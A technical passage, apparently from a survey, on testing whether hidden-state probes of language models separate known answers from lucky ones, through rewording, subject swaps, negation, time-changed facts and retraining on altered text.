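Labels for wrong answers hide differences too. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, studied wrong solutions to hard mathematics problems by Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They stopped each solution at various steps, had the model continue from there several times, and recorded the share of continuations that reached the right answer. If $V_t$ is that share after step $t$, the best chance still ahead is

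$$V_t^* = \max_{t' \ge t} V_{t'}$$

They treated a solution as beyond recovery once $V_t^*$ was 0.1 or less. For example, if the share is 0.5 before the first step and then 0.25, 0.5, 0 and 0 after steps one to four, the solution is beyond recovery from the third step. The dip to 0.25 doesn't count, because the share recovers afterwards.

Solutions labeled "wrong" fall into three groups. In some, the model had almost no chance of solving the problem from the start. In near misses, it could still have reached the right answer at every point checked. In derailed solutions, a single step ended a real chance of success.

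A probe trained on those labels predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.81, slightly better than the 0.77 to 0.78 of a classifier using features of the text. But for the larger model, the probe rated 81% of derailed solutions as at least 50% likely to be correct, compared with 47% of near misses. The share for problems the model could hardly ever solve was within two percentage points of the share for derailed solutions. The probe was therefore more likely to miss an error when the model could not recover than when another attempt might have worked.

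Subhnil and colleagues trained a second probe on the same layers to predict how often continuations from wrong solutions succeeded. The first probe scored a random derailed solution above a random near miss 76% of the time, compared with 40% for the second. The probes also differed in design, so the new labels may not fully explain the change. Still, hidden states can contain information that distinguishes near misses from derailed solutions even when a probe trained on final answers ranks them in the wrong order.

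Finding the harmful step was harder. For the smaller model, the researchers trained a probe specifically to locate it and compared it with a rule based only on the solution's length. The probe did not beat the rule in any of ten runs, although five probes averaged together did under one of two training settings. The labels may partly explain this, since each is based on only 4 to 16 continuations per step.

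The same method could not identify lucky right answers without changes. Subhnil and colleagues sorted only wrong solutions, and they counted a continuation as a success whenever its final answer was right, even if its argument was invalid.

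## Testing safety: whether a right answer survives harmless changes

A right answer is unsafe if the model could easily have given a wrong one in a similar case. A researcher can look for such errors by running the model again under slightly different conditions.

### The procedure

Start with a question that the model answered correctly, such as where Astrid Lindgren was born. Then change something that makes no difference to the true answer: the wording, the format, the text around the question, the language or the sampling seed. The answer's survival rate is the share of the $n$ changed versions that the model still gets right:

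$$\text{survival} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{the answer to version } j \text{ is right}\big]$$

The researcher should also record the probe's score on each version, because the answer and the score need not move together.

| Answer | Probe's score | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stays right | Steady | The model recalls the fact, or uses a shortcut that works in every version |
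| Stays right | Moves a lot | The probe responds to wording |
| Often fails | Steady | The probe responds to something all versions share, such as topic or difficulty |
| Often fails | Falls when the answer fails | The probe tracks whether the model will succeed on that version |

If a probe detects knowledge, its score on the original question should predict which right answers survive harmless changes. A researcher can test this by keeping only the right answers and computing how often the probe scored one that survived above one that failed. A probe could still do well on this test by detecting which questions are easy, since answers to easy questions probably survive more changes.

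The test can show that an answer is unsafe, but a survival rate of 100% does not establish that it is safe in Williamson's strict sense, because the test covers only some of the close cases. A model that fails on one version in ten will still get 30 out of 30 randomly chosen versions right about 4% of the time ($0.9^{30} \approx 0.04$).

### Repeated sampling

The sampling seed is the easiest thing to change. In the earlier example with four options, the model knew 60 answers and guessed 10 more correctly. Under greedy decoding, it repeats every guess, so all 70 right answers stay right in every rerun.

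Now suppose the researcher samples answers instead, and the model gives each option a probability of 25% when it is guessing. A lucky guess then has a 1-in-4 chance of being right on each new sample and a 1-in-64 chance of being right on all three, so the average number of the 10 lucky answers that survive would be about 0.16. Nearly all the known answers would survive if the model gave them almost all of its probability.

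The result depends on the temperature, a setting that makes sampling more or less random. At temperature $T$, the model picks option $i$ with probability

$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_k p_k^{1/T}}$$

Suppose a model gives one option a probability of 40% and the other three 20% each. It picks the most likely option 40% of the time at a temperature of 1, 47% at 0.7 and 99.7% at 0.1. A low temperature therefore hides guesswork almost as much as greedy decoding does.

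Sampling also misses guesses that follow a fixed pattern. A model that always picks the first option when it is unsure will give the same answer on every seed, so the researcher has to shuffle the options to notice. *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2025) shuffled the options in 1,000 multiple-choice questions. On the questions that a method based on token probabilities counted as known both before and after the shuffle, OLMo 2 7B gave the same answer only 10% of the time. Choosing by position could produce a figure that low.

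A model that gives the same answer across samples may still change it when the prompt changes. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, collected 995 questions that Qwen3-30B-A3B answered correctly in all 30 samples. When they added misleading context, accuracy fell to 33.8%. For example, the model consistently named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but switched to Jacob Palis when told that other AI agents agreed on Palis.

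### How far the hidden state moves

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, ran a large version of the test on 16 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They used 4,411 items, made up of 2,592 facts and 1,819 mathematics problems, with about 17 queries per item and 76,766 in total. Each item has an original question and versions that change the wording, format, context or language. For example, one item is about the native language of the writer Aagje Deken, and the correct answer is Dutch in every version. The models answered each query once, with greedy decoding, so the test did not measure whether answers change under random sampling.

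Shi and colleagues tested whether the hidden state behind a right answer stays stable when the question changes. Their measure, latent state stability, uses the hidden state at the last token before the answer. It compares this state for the original question with its average over all versions of one kind, such as the translations.

Translating questions into another language shifts all their hidden states in a similar way, so some of the movement has nothing to do with the particular fact. The researchers use other items to fit a rotation, a rescaling and a shift that undo this common movement. They then measure how far the item's corrected state is from the original and divide by the typical distance between the states for two different facts of the same type. A result of 1 means the change moved the state as far as switching to another fact typically would.

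They take the median over the kinds of change and average it over the last quarter of the layers. If $D$ is the result, then

$$\text{latent state stability} = \frac{1}{1+D}$$

An item that doesn't move scores 1, and one that moves as far as the typical distance between two facts scores 0.5. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 0.407 on facts, which corresponds to moving about 1.5 times that distance. That is a large movement, though not necessarily towards a different fact.

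Shi and colleagues tested whether stability matters for behaviour, using only items that a model answered correctly in their original form. They held out one kind of change at a time, computed stability from the others, and measured accuracy on the held-out kind. For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy was 83.8% on stable items and 66.3% on unstable ones. All of these items were labelled "right", so the label did not capture this difference in how well the answers held up.

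It is less clear that the hidden state reveals this difference better than the output does. Features of Qwen2.5-7B's output alone predicted failures with an AUROC of 0.715. Adding the stability of the latent state raised this only to 0.717, and also adding a measure of whether the distances among facts of the same type keep their order raised it to 0.733. Much of what makes an item unstable may therefore already be visible in the output.

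Stability does not rise steadily with size. The table gives each model's average stability over facts and mathematics, ordered from smallest to largest within each family.

| Family | Sizes, in billions of parameters | Latent state stability |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 3, 7, 14, 32 | 0.475, 0.516, 0.545, 0.480 |
| OLMo 2 | 1, 7, 13, 32 | 0.431, 0.542, 0.606, 0.532 |
| Gemma 3 | 1, 4, 12, 27 | 0.585, 0.677, 0.650, 0.684 |
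| Llama 3 | 1, 3, 8, 70 | 0.538, 0.617, 0.646, 0.666 |

The largest Qwen and OLMo models were more accurate but less stable than the next size down. However, these comparisons between models depend heavily on how the hidden states are processed. Shi and colleagues first mapped all hidden states into a common space, and when they skipped this step, the resulting ranking of models had a correlation of only 0.47 with the original.

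### Whether the probe's score should stay the same

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that confidence should depend only on what a question and an answer mean, so it requires the same score for equivalent wordings. That requirement seems right for a measure of what a model knows. But a correctness probe predicts whether the model will answer correctly, so if a clumsy wording makes the model fail, a good probe's score should fall too.

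In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested how much the scores changed when they kept each question fixed but worded the instruction in ten ways, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". They compared scores only when the answer's meaning stayed the same. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores of an in-advance probe based on P(IK) had an average standard deviation of 0.02 on science questions and 0.03 on PopQA questions. For SAPLMA, a probe that reads the end of the answer, the figures were 0.11 and 0.08.

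The in-advance probe was more stable, but because it reads only the question, it also gave the same score to answers with different meanings. Xia and colleagues use a simulation to show that stability proves little. They gave each question a random difficulty and scored every answer by that difficulty alone. The scores were perfectly stable and had an AUROC of 0.83, although they contained no information about the answers.

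A longer conversation can change a probe's score more than rewording an instruction does. *Not One Belief* (2026) tracked a correctness probe on Qwen2.5-7B over several turns and found that the probe's score rose on questions the model kept getting wrong. The rise was just as clear when the model's answer stayed identical, so a change of answer cannot explain the rise. The effect may be specific to that model, because in three comparisons with other models, the scores of 29% to 59% of probes trained on shuffled labels changed as much as the real probe's.

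Zhao and colleagues tested whether small changes, such as adding a space, a typo or one worked example, altered the verdicts of six methods that sort questions into those a model knows and those it doesn't. One of the methods, a classifier on hidden states, gave the same verdict before and after a change on 56% to 86% of the questions across three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A method that labeled a random 60% of questions "known" each time would give the same verdict on 52% of questions.

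These reversals may not show up in an overall score. For Mistral 7B, the classifier's score for finding knowledge gaps rose slightly, from 0.64 on the original prompts to 0.68 on prompts with added spaces, typos and shuffled options, even though about a fifth of its verdicts changed.

Different methods also contradicted one another. On one dataset, the classifier agreed on only 7% of questions with a method that asks Mistral whether it needs more information. Much of this disagreement comes from where each method sets its cut-off, since a method that accepts nearly everything will rarely agree with one that rejects nearly everything. A stable verdict can also be wrong. After Zhao and colleagues added a worked example, the method based on token probabilities kept almost all its verdicts for Mistral. But on 32% of the questions that the method counted as known both times, Mistral gave two different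 answers, at most one of which can be right.

### Unfamiliar phrasing

A probe may fail on reworded text only because it was trained on ordinary text. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by training a new probe for each kind of change. The study took true and false statements and added typos and stray punctuation, translated them into French and Spanish, or rearranged them to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*. It then tested each probe on new statements altered in the same way as its training statements. If a probe still failed, the hidden states themselves had probably become less informative.

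They measured how unfamiliar each altered set was by its perplexity. For a text of $N$ tokens $u_1, \dots, u_N$, this is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i \mid u_1,\dots,u_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

On simple statements in their original form, probes for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96. The AUROC fell as the phrasing became less familiar, and so did the AUROC of P(True), which uses the model's own verdict. The decline also appeared on other datasets and in other models, though it was almost absent in Gemma 3 4B and steepest in Llama 3.1 70B. Translating the statements lowered the AUROC more than their perplexity would suggest, so unfamiliarity as measured by perplexity doesn't fully explain the decline.

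Haller and colleagues also looked separately at exam questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in their standard form. The probes' AUROC started higher on these questions but fell at nearly the same rate as the phrasing became odder, with a standardised slope of −0.67 compared with −0.53 for all questions. A right answer on the standard version was therefore no sign that the probes would still detect the truth in odd phrasing. The slopes describe groups of questions, so they cannot identify which right answers were lucky.

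Milder changes do much less damage. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) trained a probe for Qwen2-7B only on original answers to questions about common misconceptions, then tested it on simple templated restatements of answers to new questions. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.926. Hidden states can therefore keep right and wrong answers separate after ordinary rephrasing, yet lose much of that separation when the text becomes strange.

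### Moving the boundary of truth

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested stability with a different method, P-StaT. Besides true and false statements, they used statements that are neither, some about invented things, such as the city of Norminsk, and others about well-known fiction, such as Bikini Bottom. They trained one probe to separate true statements from everything else, and another that also counted the statements about invented things as true. If the first probe classed a true statement as true and the second didn't, they called it a retraction.

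Across 16 models, the second probe retracted 2.1% of true statements about cities, 4.5% of those about medical treatments and 32.7% of those about word definitions. The retracted definitions were nearly half of those the first probe had classed as true. When well-known fiction was counted as true instead, the retraction rate was at most 4.1%.

This tests how stable the probe's verdicts are when a researcher labels other statements differently. It is not a safety test of the model, because the hidden states of the true statements are the same for both probes.

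Dies and colleagues also tested the models' own verdicts by putting 100 of the invented statements in the prompt. The models then retracted 36.3% of the true statements about cities, which was 59% of those they had previously called true. That is a large loss, but adding 100 statements about places that don't exist is not a small change to the prompt.

### What counts as a nearby change

An extra space is clearly harmless, but a false claim that several other agents support is different because it is a kind of evidence. A person who accepted it might still have known the answer beforehand. The claim can also change the method, as in the grandmother's case, because the model may answer from the prompt instead of from memory.

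Xu and colleagues also used a fairer kind of interference, in which the context contains only true statements about the wrong subject. For example, a question about Newton might follow several facts about Leibniz. Nothing in the context contradicts the right answer, so a model that switches to Leibniz has made an error it could easily make in ordinary use.

Other changes may stop the model from understanding the question. A typo can turn one unfamiliar name into another, and the model may read some languages poorly. Researchers could check for this by stating the fact in a short passage and then asking the altered question. If the model still fails, the change wasn't harmless, and a failure without the passage is no evidence that the model lacked the fact.

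Researchers should also settle the list of changes before the test. Otherwise, a researcher who already believes the model knows an answer can dismiss every version it gets wrong as too distant from the original.

### Missing knowledge or poor access

When an answer fails the test, the model may have been lucky the first time, or it may have stored the fact but failed to retrieve it from the new version. Xu and colleagues provide good evidence that stored facts can fail to be retrieved. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on 100 facts it had previously got wrong. Training on reworded questions and answers brought its accuracy on the plain questions to 92.4%, but it averaged only 30.9% under interference. Training it to give the same answers in many different contexts produced almost the same accuracy on the plain questions, 93.0%, but 60.6% under interference. Both models had learned the facts from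 their training, so their right answers to the plain questions are unlikely to have been luck.

Shi and colleagues tested access more directly by running a changed version of a question and replacing the hidden state at its final token with the one from the original question. In the last quarter of the layers, this recovered the right answer at a rate of 0.87, compared with 0.07 when the replacement came from a different fact of the same type. The hidden state in those layers therefore contains the information the model needs to answer.

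But by those layers, the model may already have worked out the answer to the original question, in which case the replacement supplies it. Between 40% and 50% of the way through the layers, the replacement from the same fact did hardly better than the one from a different fact (0.38 against 0.36). The experiment therefore doesn't show that the model could have found the answer from the changed version alone.

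Some failures come from how the test is graded. Many multiple-choice tests score a model by the probability it gives to the text of each option, so a right option can lose because it is awkwardly worded. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) found that better wordings raised the scores of right and wrong options almost equally. The small differences between these increases still changed accuracy, from a loss of 1.9 points on one English test to a gain of 4.0 points on a Spanish one. A researcher who looked only at accuracy could mistake such a change for a change in what the model knew.

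### Shortcuts that survive

Xu and colleagues suggest asking about related facts as well, on the grounds that a model with a firm belief should also know what surrounds it. They multiply the share of right answers to the main question, $p_0$, by the geometric mean of the shares for its $m$ neighbours:

$$\text{neighbour consistency} = p_0\left(\prod_{i=1}^{m}p_i\right)^{1/m}$$

If a model always gets the main question right, and gets four neighbours right 100%, 100%, 50% and 20% of the time, its score is $0.1^{1/4} \approx 0.56$.

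This score helps predict which answers will survive. Xu and colleagues took questions that four models answered with perfect consistency and compared the 35% with the highest scores to the 35% with the lowest. When other agents pressured the models, accuracy fell by 11% to 19% in the high-scoring group and by 23% to 29% in the low-scoring group.

For Astrid Lindgren, though, natural neighbouring questions include her nationality and the language she wrote in, and a model can infer both from her name. A model that did so would get a high score without having stored anything about her. Questions about her books would be harder to answer from her name, but a model can know her books without knowing where she was born.

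In the earlier example with predictable luck, 18 of the model's 78 right answers came from shortcuts. The safety test could miss all 18. Unlike random guesses, they would probably stay right with new seeds, typos and translation into French, because the model would apply the same shortcut each time.

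## Testing sensitivity: whether the verdict changes when the truth changes

A model that infers a person's country from their name, such as "Sweden" from Astrid Lindgren, is wrong only when the name suggests the wrong country. To test for sensitivity, a researcher has to change the truth while keeping a cue such as the name the same, and see whether the answer changes.

In some tasks the prompt determines what is true, so a researcher can change the truth by editing the prompt. In the maze task, for example, changing one instruction makes the stated position wrong. A researcher can't change the truth of a stored fact, such as Lindgren's birth in Sweden, and needs a stand-in for a world in which the fact is different. The main options are to ask about a similar subject with a different answer, negate the statement, use a fact that has changed over time, or alter the training text.

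If the question changes from Lindgren to someone born outside Sweden, an after-answer probe that gave "Sweden" a high score should now give it a low one. An in-advance probe's score should fall only if the model gets the new question wrong.

### Swapping the subject

Tove Jansson, who created the Moomins, also had a Swedish-looking name and wrote children's books in Swedish, but she was born in Helsinki. A model that relies on the name or the language will answer "Sweden" for both authors. The swap changes the true answer while keeping the wording, the type of answer and most of the cues the same.

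A swap can mislead whether the model passes or fails. A model that passes may have stored Jansson's birthplace but still infer Lindgren's from her name. A model that fails may know where Lindgren was born but have stored nothing about the person swapped in. This second risk is common because people whose names suggest the wrong country are rare and often obscure. It would help to use several swaps per question, with subjects of similar fame, and to look at the wrong answers. Answering "Sweden" for Jansson suggests that the model used her name, while answering "Peru" does not.

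In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) ran an early test of how much a model's answers depend on the subject of the prompt. They studied BERT-large, an older language model that fills in blanks, with prompts such as "Steve Jobs was born in" followed by a blank. In LAMA, the usual test set, the five most common answers cover 48% of the questions for the average relation. Cao and colleagues built a second set, WIKI-UNI, with the same 41 relations but an equal number of questions for each answer, so that the top five cover only 8%.

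BERT's answers hardly changed between LAMA and WIKI-UNI. It gave one of its five most common answers to 58% of the questions on LAMA and 52% on WIKI-UNI. Its accuracy fell from 30.4% to 16.5%. When the researchers hid the subject and left only the wording, BERT's predictions for the blank stayed similar overall, with a correlation above 0.6 in more than half of the relations.

BERT could score higher on a factual test when the prompt asked about the wrong fact. On questions about where people had worked, the prompt "used to work in" gave 11.0% right answers, while "was born in" gave 40.3%, because the birthplaces BERT predicted most often happened to match the workplaces that were common in the test. Cao and colleagues call this "guided guessing", in which the prompt's wording suggests the answers and the subject has only a small effect on which one the model chooses.

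These comparisons concern the overall spread of answers, so they can't identify which right answers were guesses. WIKI-UNI also includes more questions with rare answers, which BERT may never have learned. BERT is far weaker than current models, so we can infer little about those from its results, but the method still applies. If accuracy depends on a few answers being common, the model was probably not recalling much.

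*E-BERT* (2019) takes a blunter approach and deletes questions whose answers can be guessed from a name. If BERT considers either part of the name Jean Marais typically French, the question about his language is deleted. *A Survey on Knowledge-Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) lists six models' scores on one part of LAMA before and after the deletion, and all six scores fell by 6 to 9 points. The deletion makes the test harder to pass by guessing from names, but it doesn't show which individual answers were guessed and which were known, because a model may well know that Marais spoke French.

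Shi and colleagues replaced each fact with another of the same type that had a different subject and answer, though they were checking their stability measure and not a correctness probe. In three models, this swap changed latent state stability by 0.44 to 0.47, compared with 0.12 to 0.27 for changes that kept the fact the same. Hidden states therefore respond more to the fact than to its phrasing. However, the subject and the answer changed together, so a hidden state that contained only the subject's name would also have changed.

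### Negating the statement

Negating a statement reverses its truth value but keeps its subject and nearly all its words. "The earth orbits the sun" is true and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" is false, so a probe that classifies statements should give them opposite verdicts.

In *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, Levinstein and Herrmann found that a probe's verdict often doesn't change when the truth does. They trained probes, which were small neural networks, on LLaMA 30b's hidden states to separate true from false statements about animals, cities, companies and other subjects. The probes did well on new subjects, but five of the six did worse than chance on negated statements. They still did poorly after the researchers added the un-negated versions of the test statements, along with negated statements on another subject, to the training data.

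They conclude that the probes had probably learned some feature that accompanies truth in the training statements, such as "true and contains no negation". Other candidates are "commonly believed" and "easily verified online". More data can rule out some of these but not all, because researchers can only train on statements they can label with confidence, and most of those are widely believed and easy to verify.

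Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, reply that the model is responsible for the failure, not the probe. They trained four kinds of probe on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on every topic with Llama 2 7B, succeeded on four with Llama 3.1 8B, and succeeded on all six with Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. In the stronger models, the kind of probe hardly mattered. Any AUROC above 0.5 counted as success, which is a low threshold, but the probes clearly did better with stronger models.

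Poulis and colleagues add that the layer matters. They separated a direction that reverses under negation from one that indicates truth whether or not a statement is negated. At layer 7 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general one for about 10%. At layer 12 each accounted for about 33%, and deeper in the model the general direction accounted for the larger share. Bao and colleagues read Llama 3.1 8B at about layer 12, so its failures on two topics may come partly from reading too early a layer. That can't explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result, because they read the last layer and two others close to it. Bao and colleagues' explanation, that the model is weaker, fits that result better.

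Passing the negation test is also weak evidence. Levinstein and Herrmann tried contrast-consistent search, which uses no truth labels and trains a probe to give a statement and its negation scores that are far apart and sum to about 1. Their probes met both conditions but were only 50% to 57% accurate. In principle, a probe that detected only the word "not" could also meet them.

A probe that handles negation perfectly may still not separate knowledge from luck. A model that infers Lindgren's birthplace from her name can treat "She was born in Sweden" as true and "She was not born in Sweden" as false, just as it could if it had recalled the fact. Negation tests show whether a probe follows the truth value the model assigns, but not how the model arrived at that value.

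It also leaves open the possibility that a probe detects what is commonly believed rather than what is true. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) addressed that problem by keeping the truth fixed and changing the speaker instead. They had three models play characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and collected 8,916 human-reviewed responses. Many of the eight probes they tested failed to flag the falsehoods reliably, particularly when the right and wrong answers came from the same character.

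### Facts that changed over time

Some facts have changed over time. Elizabeth II was the British monarch in 2020 and Charles III was in 2024, so changing only the year in the question "Who was the British monarch in 2020?" changes the right answer. A model that always names the monarch it has read about most will be wrong for one of the two years.

This stand-in doesn't work for birthplaces, which never change. It works for office-holders, records and populations, but training text usually contains less about recent years. A model can therefore fail on the later date because its training data contains too little about that date, not because it relies on a shortcut.

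A probe can also appear to detect correctness when it only detects dates. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes this problem in tests that mix easy questions about older events with questions about events after the training text ends. Nearly all the right answers then concern older events, so a classifier can predict correctness by detecting a mention of 2025. The paper's remedy is to add obscure questions about older events that the model gets wrong, and to fit the probe only on questions about older events. It also compares each probe with a classifier that uses only features of the prompt, such as the year, subject area, length and keywords.

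A cleaner version would leave the date out of the question. A researcher could ask "Who is the British monarch?" before and after training the same model further on later text. Because the question is identical both times, any change in the answer or the probe's score must come from the extra training. But the later text covers much more than the succession, so the training could also change the hidden states for unrelated reasons.

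### Altering the training text

The most direct stand-in is to change what the model reads in training. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, describe retraining on altered text as the classic way to show what causes an answer, but call it "highly impractical" for large models. They instead estimate its result from existing models and texts. Let $X$ be whether a place is the one that most often appears alongside a person in the text, and $Y$ whether the model names that place. They compare cases that share the same values $z$ of the other relevant variables and then average:

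$$P(Y \mid do(X)) = \sum_z P(Y \mid X, Z=z)\,P(Z=z)$$

The notation $do(X)$ means setting $X$ by intervention instead of observing it. Elazar and colleagues found that word associations significantly influenced the answers of the 32 models they studied. The accuracy of their estimate of this influence depends on the list of variables they used, whereas retraining the models would not depend on such a list.

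They also point out that a good model should sometimes guess from a name. If the training text doesn't include Enrico Fermi's birthplace, Rome is a sensible guess. Relying on the name is a failing only if the text did include the birthplace.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, changed what Llama 3.3 70B Instruct had learned by training it further, on one falsehood at a time. For each of 24 falsehoods, they wrote a detailed description of a world in which it is true, for example one where bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. A language model turned each description into 40,000 varied documents, such as news articles and textbook pages, and the researchers trained Llama on these together with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

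They then trained a truth probe on unrelated general knowledge and applied it to the altered facts. For most falsehoods other than the most blatant, such as a changed law of gravity, the probe usually classed the falsehood as true and the original fact as false. This is good evidence that such probes don't detect only wording or difficulty. The wording of the test statements had not changed, so something the model had learned must have reversed the verdict.

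However, a persuasive instruction in the prompt also reversed the probe's verdict on most falsehoods, without any training. The prompted models often stopped asserting the falsehood when another model argued against it, whereas the trained models mostly kept asserting it. A reversed verdict can therefore come from text in the model's context, as in the grandmother's case, and doesn't show that the model has stored the falsehood.

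Slocum and colleagues also ran a stricter test on Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 falsehoods and 20 truths, included 20 facts they had not implanted, and trained probes to find the falsehoods, testing each probe on a topic left out of its training. The probes caught most of the falsehoods but missed all those about events after the model's original training and three of the five about plausible earlier events. Even when a probe succeeded, it may have detected something other than disbelief. One probe responded partly to how normal a text seemed, and the generated documents used more words of surprise than ordinary web pages.

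The amount of training text is also a problem, because training on many documents about one falsehood can bias the model's internal activity towards that topic, and a probe could respond to the bias. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found this bias after the same kind of training, with 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or some 20 million tokens about one falsehood. Using fewer documents or mixing in more unrelated text reduced the bias, but also affected how far the model accepted the falsehood.

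Suppose Llama answers "Norway" after training on 40,000 documents that say Lindgren was born there. This shows that it can store such a fact, but the original model may still have inferred "Sweden" from her name. A fair test would replace each original mention of her birthplace with a Norwegian one and retrain the model. If the new model answered "Norway", that many mentions would be enough for recall. It would also be useful to retrain with the mentions deleted. If the model still answered "Sweden", a shortcut would be enough to produce that answer, although the original model may have recalled the fact anyway.

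Small models trained on invented people, like those of Wang and colleagues, would be a cheap way to run both experiments.

### Facts missing from the training text

*LUMOS* avoids retraining by using facts that were never in the training text. It studies three sizes of OLMo 2, a family of models whose training text is public, and sorts answers by whether the text contained the fact and whether the answer was right. For facts in the text, another model wrote four-option questions from passages in it. For missing facts, the paper uses events from after the models' release.

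Some events are predictable, so the researchers also made a filtered set. They asked all three models each question 11 times without the options and dropped any question that was ever answered correctly. The table compares facts from web text with current events for the smallest and largest models. The probe scores are averages over right options, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Fact in the text | Fact missing, filtered | Fact missing, unfiltered |
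|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 7 billion parameters | 70.1% | 32.9% | 47.5% |
| Accuracy, 32 billion | 80.2% | 43.8% | 60.5% |
| Average probe score, 7 billion | 0.833 | 0.643 | 0.808 |
| Average probe score, 32 billion | 0.783 | 0.511 | 0.830 |

The last column shows that the larger model correctly answered 60.5% of the questions about events after its release, where chance is 25%. It cannot have recalled those events, so most of these right answers must come from earlier knowledge that made the outcome predictable, from implausible wrong options, or from luck.

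The probe scores are just as high there as for facts in the text. On the filtered questions they are much lower, but those are by design the questions that the models find hardest, so the gap may reflect difficulty and not exposure. (On a second set of recent questions, RealTime QA, the scores stayed low even without the filter, at 0.416 and 0.512, so the pattern isn't uniform.)

This weakens one of the paper's main conclusions. For subjects that appear exactly once in the training text, the smallest model was right 53.6% of the time, but the average probe score was 0.843. *LUMOS* interprets the difference as knowledge the model has stored but fails to express. Yet the same model's probe averaged 0.808 on unfiltered current events, which the model cannot have stored. An average score for right options also isn't comparable with accuracy, because a probe could get a high average by scoring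 every option highly.

A model's accuracy on missing facts also gives a rough estimate of how often it is right without recall. With the earlier formula $K = (A-g)/(1-g)$ and a guessing rate of 25%, the smallest model would know about 38% of the answers about rare subjects. If the guessing rate is instead 47.5%, the model's accuracy on unfiltered current events, it would know only 12%. The two kinds of question differ too much for the second figure to be reliable, but the estimate depends heavily on the guessing rate.

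*LUMOS* also reports that the largest model judged its own answers well when the fact was in the text and poorly when it wasn't. On academic questions, its verdicts were right 83.8% of the time, but 83.0% of its answers were right, so approving every answer would have done almost as well. The researchers acknowledge that they did not account for the proportion of right answers.

Missing text rules out recall, unless the search overlooked a paraphrase, but present text does not rule out a shortcut.

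### Combining the two tests

Rewording a question catches unstable answers and a matched swap catches shortcuts, so the two tests together sort right answers into four groups:

| | Passes the matched swap | Fails the matched swap |
|---|---|---|
| **Survives rewording** | Safe and sensitive: probably recall | Safe only: probably a shortcut, such as a name |
| **Fails when reworded** | Sensitive only: probably a stored fact that the model can reach from some wordings | Neither: probably a guess |

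"Safe" here means only that the answer survives rewording, which is less than Pritchard's or Williamson's versions of safety require.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 right answers about birthplaces, and 700 of them survive rewording. Of those 700, 550 also pass a matched-name swap. Of the 300 that don't survive, 60 pass the swap. (All of these figures are invented.)

| | Passes the swap | Fails the swap | Total |
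|---|---|---|---|
| Survives rewording | 550 | 150 | 700 |
| Fails when reworded | 60 | 240 | 300 |

A researcher who used only the rewording test would credit the model with 700 known answers, of which 150 probably came from names. One who used only correctness labels would credit it with 1,000.

### Known against lucky, among right answers only

With these groups, a researcher can test directly whether a probe detects knowledge. The test leaves out all the wrong answers and measures how often the probe scores a known right answer above a lucky one:

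$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{right}} = P(s_{\text{known}} > s_{\text{lucky}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{known}} = s_{\text{lucky}})$$

Here $s$ is the probe's score. Both answers in every pair are right, so a probe that detects only whether an answer is right gets 0.5, however accurately it does so.

A probe can have a high AUROC on correctness and still do little to separate known answers from lucky ones, as in the earlier example of predictable luck. The model gave 60 known right answers and 18 lucky ones, 16 of them from a reliable shortcut. The probe gave the same high score to known questions and to those with the reliable shortcut, and its AUROC on correctness was 0.896. Among right answers only, it ranked the known answer above the lucky one in 120 of the 1,080 pairs and tied them in the other 960, for an AUROC of 0.556.

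The choice of lucky answers matters as well. In the birthplace example, take the 550 answers that passed both tests as known and the 390 that failed the swap as lucky, and leave out the 60 unclear ones. Suppose a probe detects only stability and gives all 700 surviving answers the same high score and the rest a low one. It ranks the 550 known answers above the 240 guesses and ties them with the 150 shortcuts, so its AUROC is

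$$\frac{550 \times 240 + \tfrac{1}{2}(550 \times 150)}{550 \times 390} = 0.81$$

The probe can't tell recall from a shortcut at all, even though it looks like a decent detector of knowledge. Comparing the 550 only with the 150 would show this, because the AUROC would be 0.5.

Mistakes in the labels also limit how high any probe can score. Suppose the model recalls 606 of the 700 surviving answers and infers 94. The swap wrongly fails 61 of the recalled answers, because the matched person was too obscure, and wrongly passes 5 of the inferred ones. The researcher again sees 550 passes and 150 failures. A perfect detector of knowledge would have an AUROC of only 0.79 on these labels, since 61 of the 150 "lucky" answers are known. A real probe that scores 0.70 might therefore detect knowledge better than its score suggests.

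Fame could bias the result in the other direction, because known answers probably concern more famous people than lucky answers do. A probe that detects fame would then score well above 0.5. The researcher should compare answers about people with similar page views and check whether another model's hidden states predict the split between known and lucky answers equally well.

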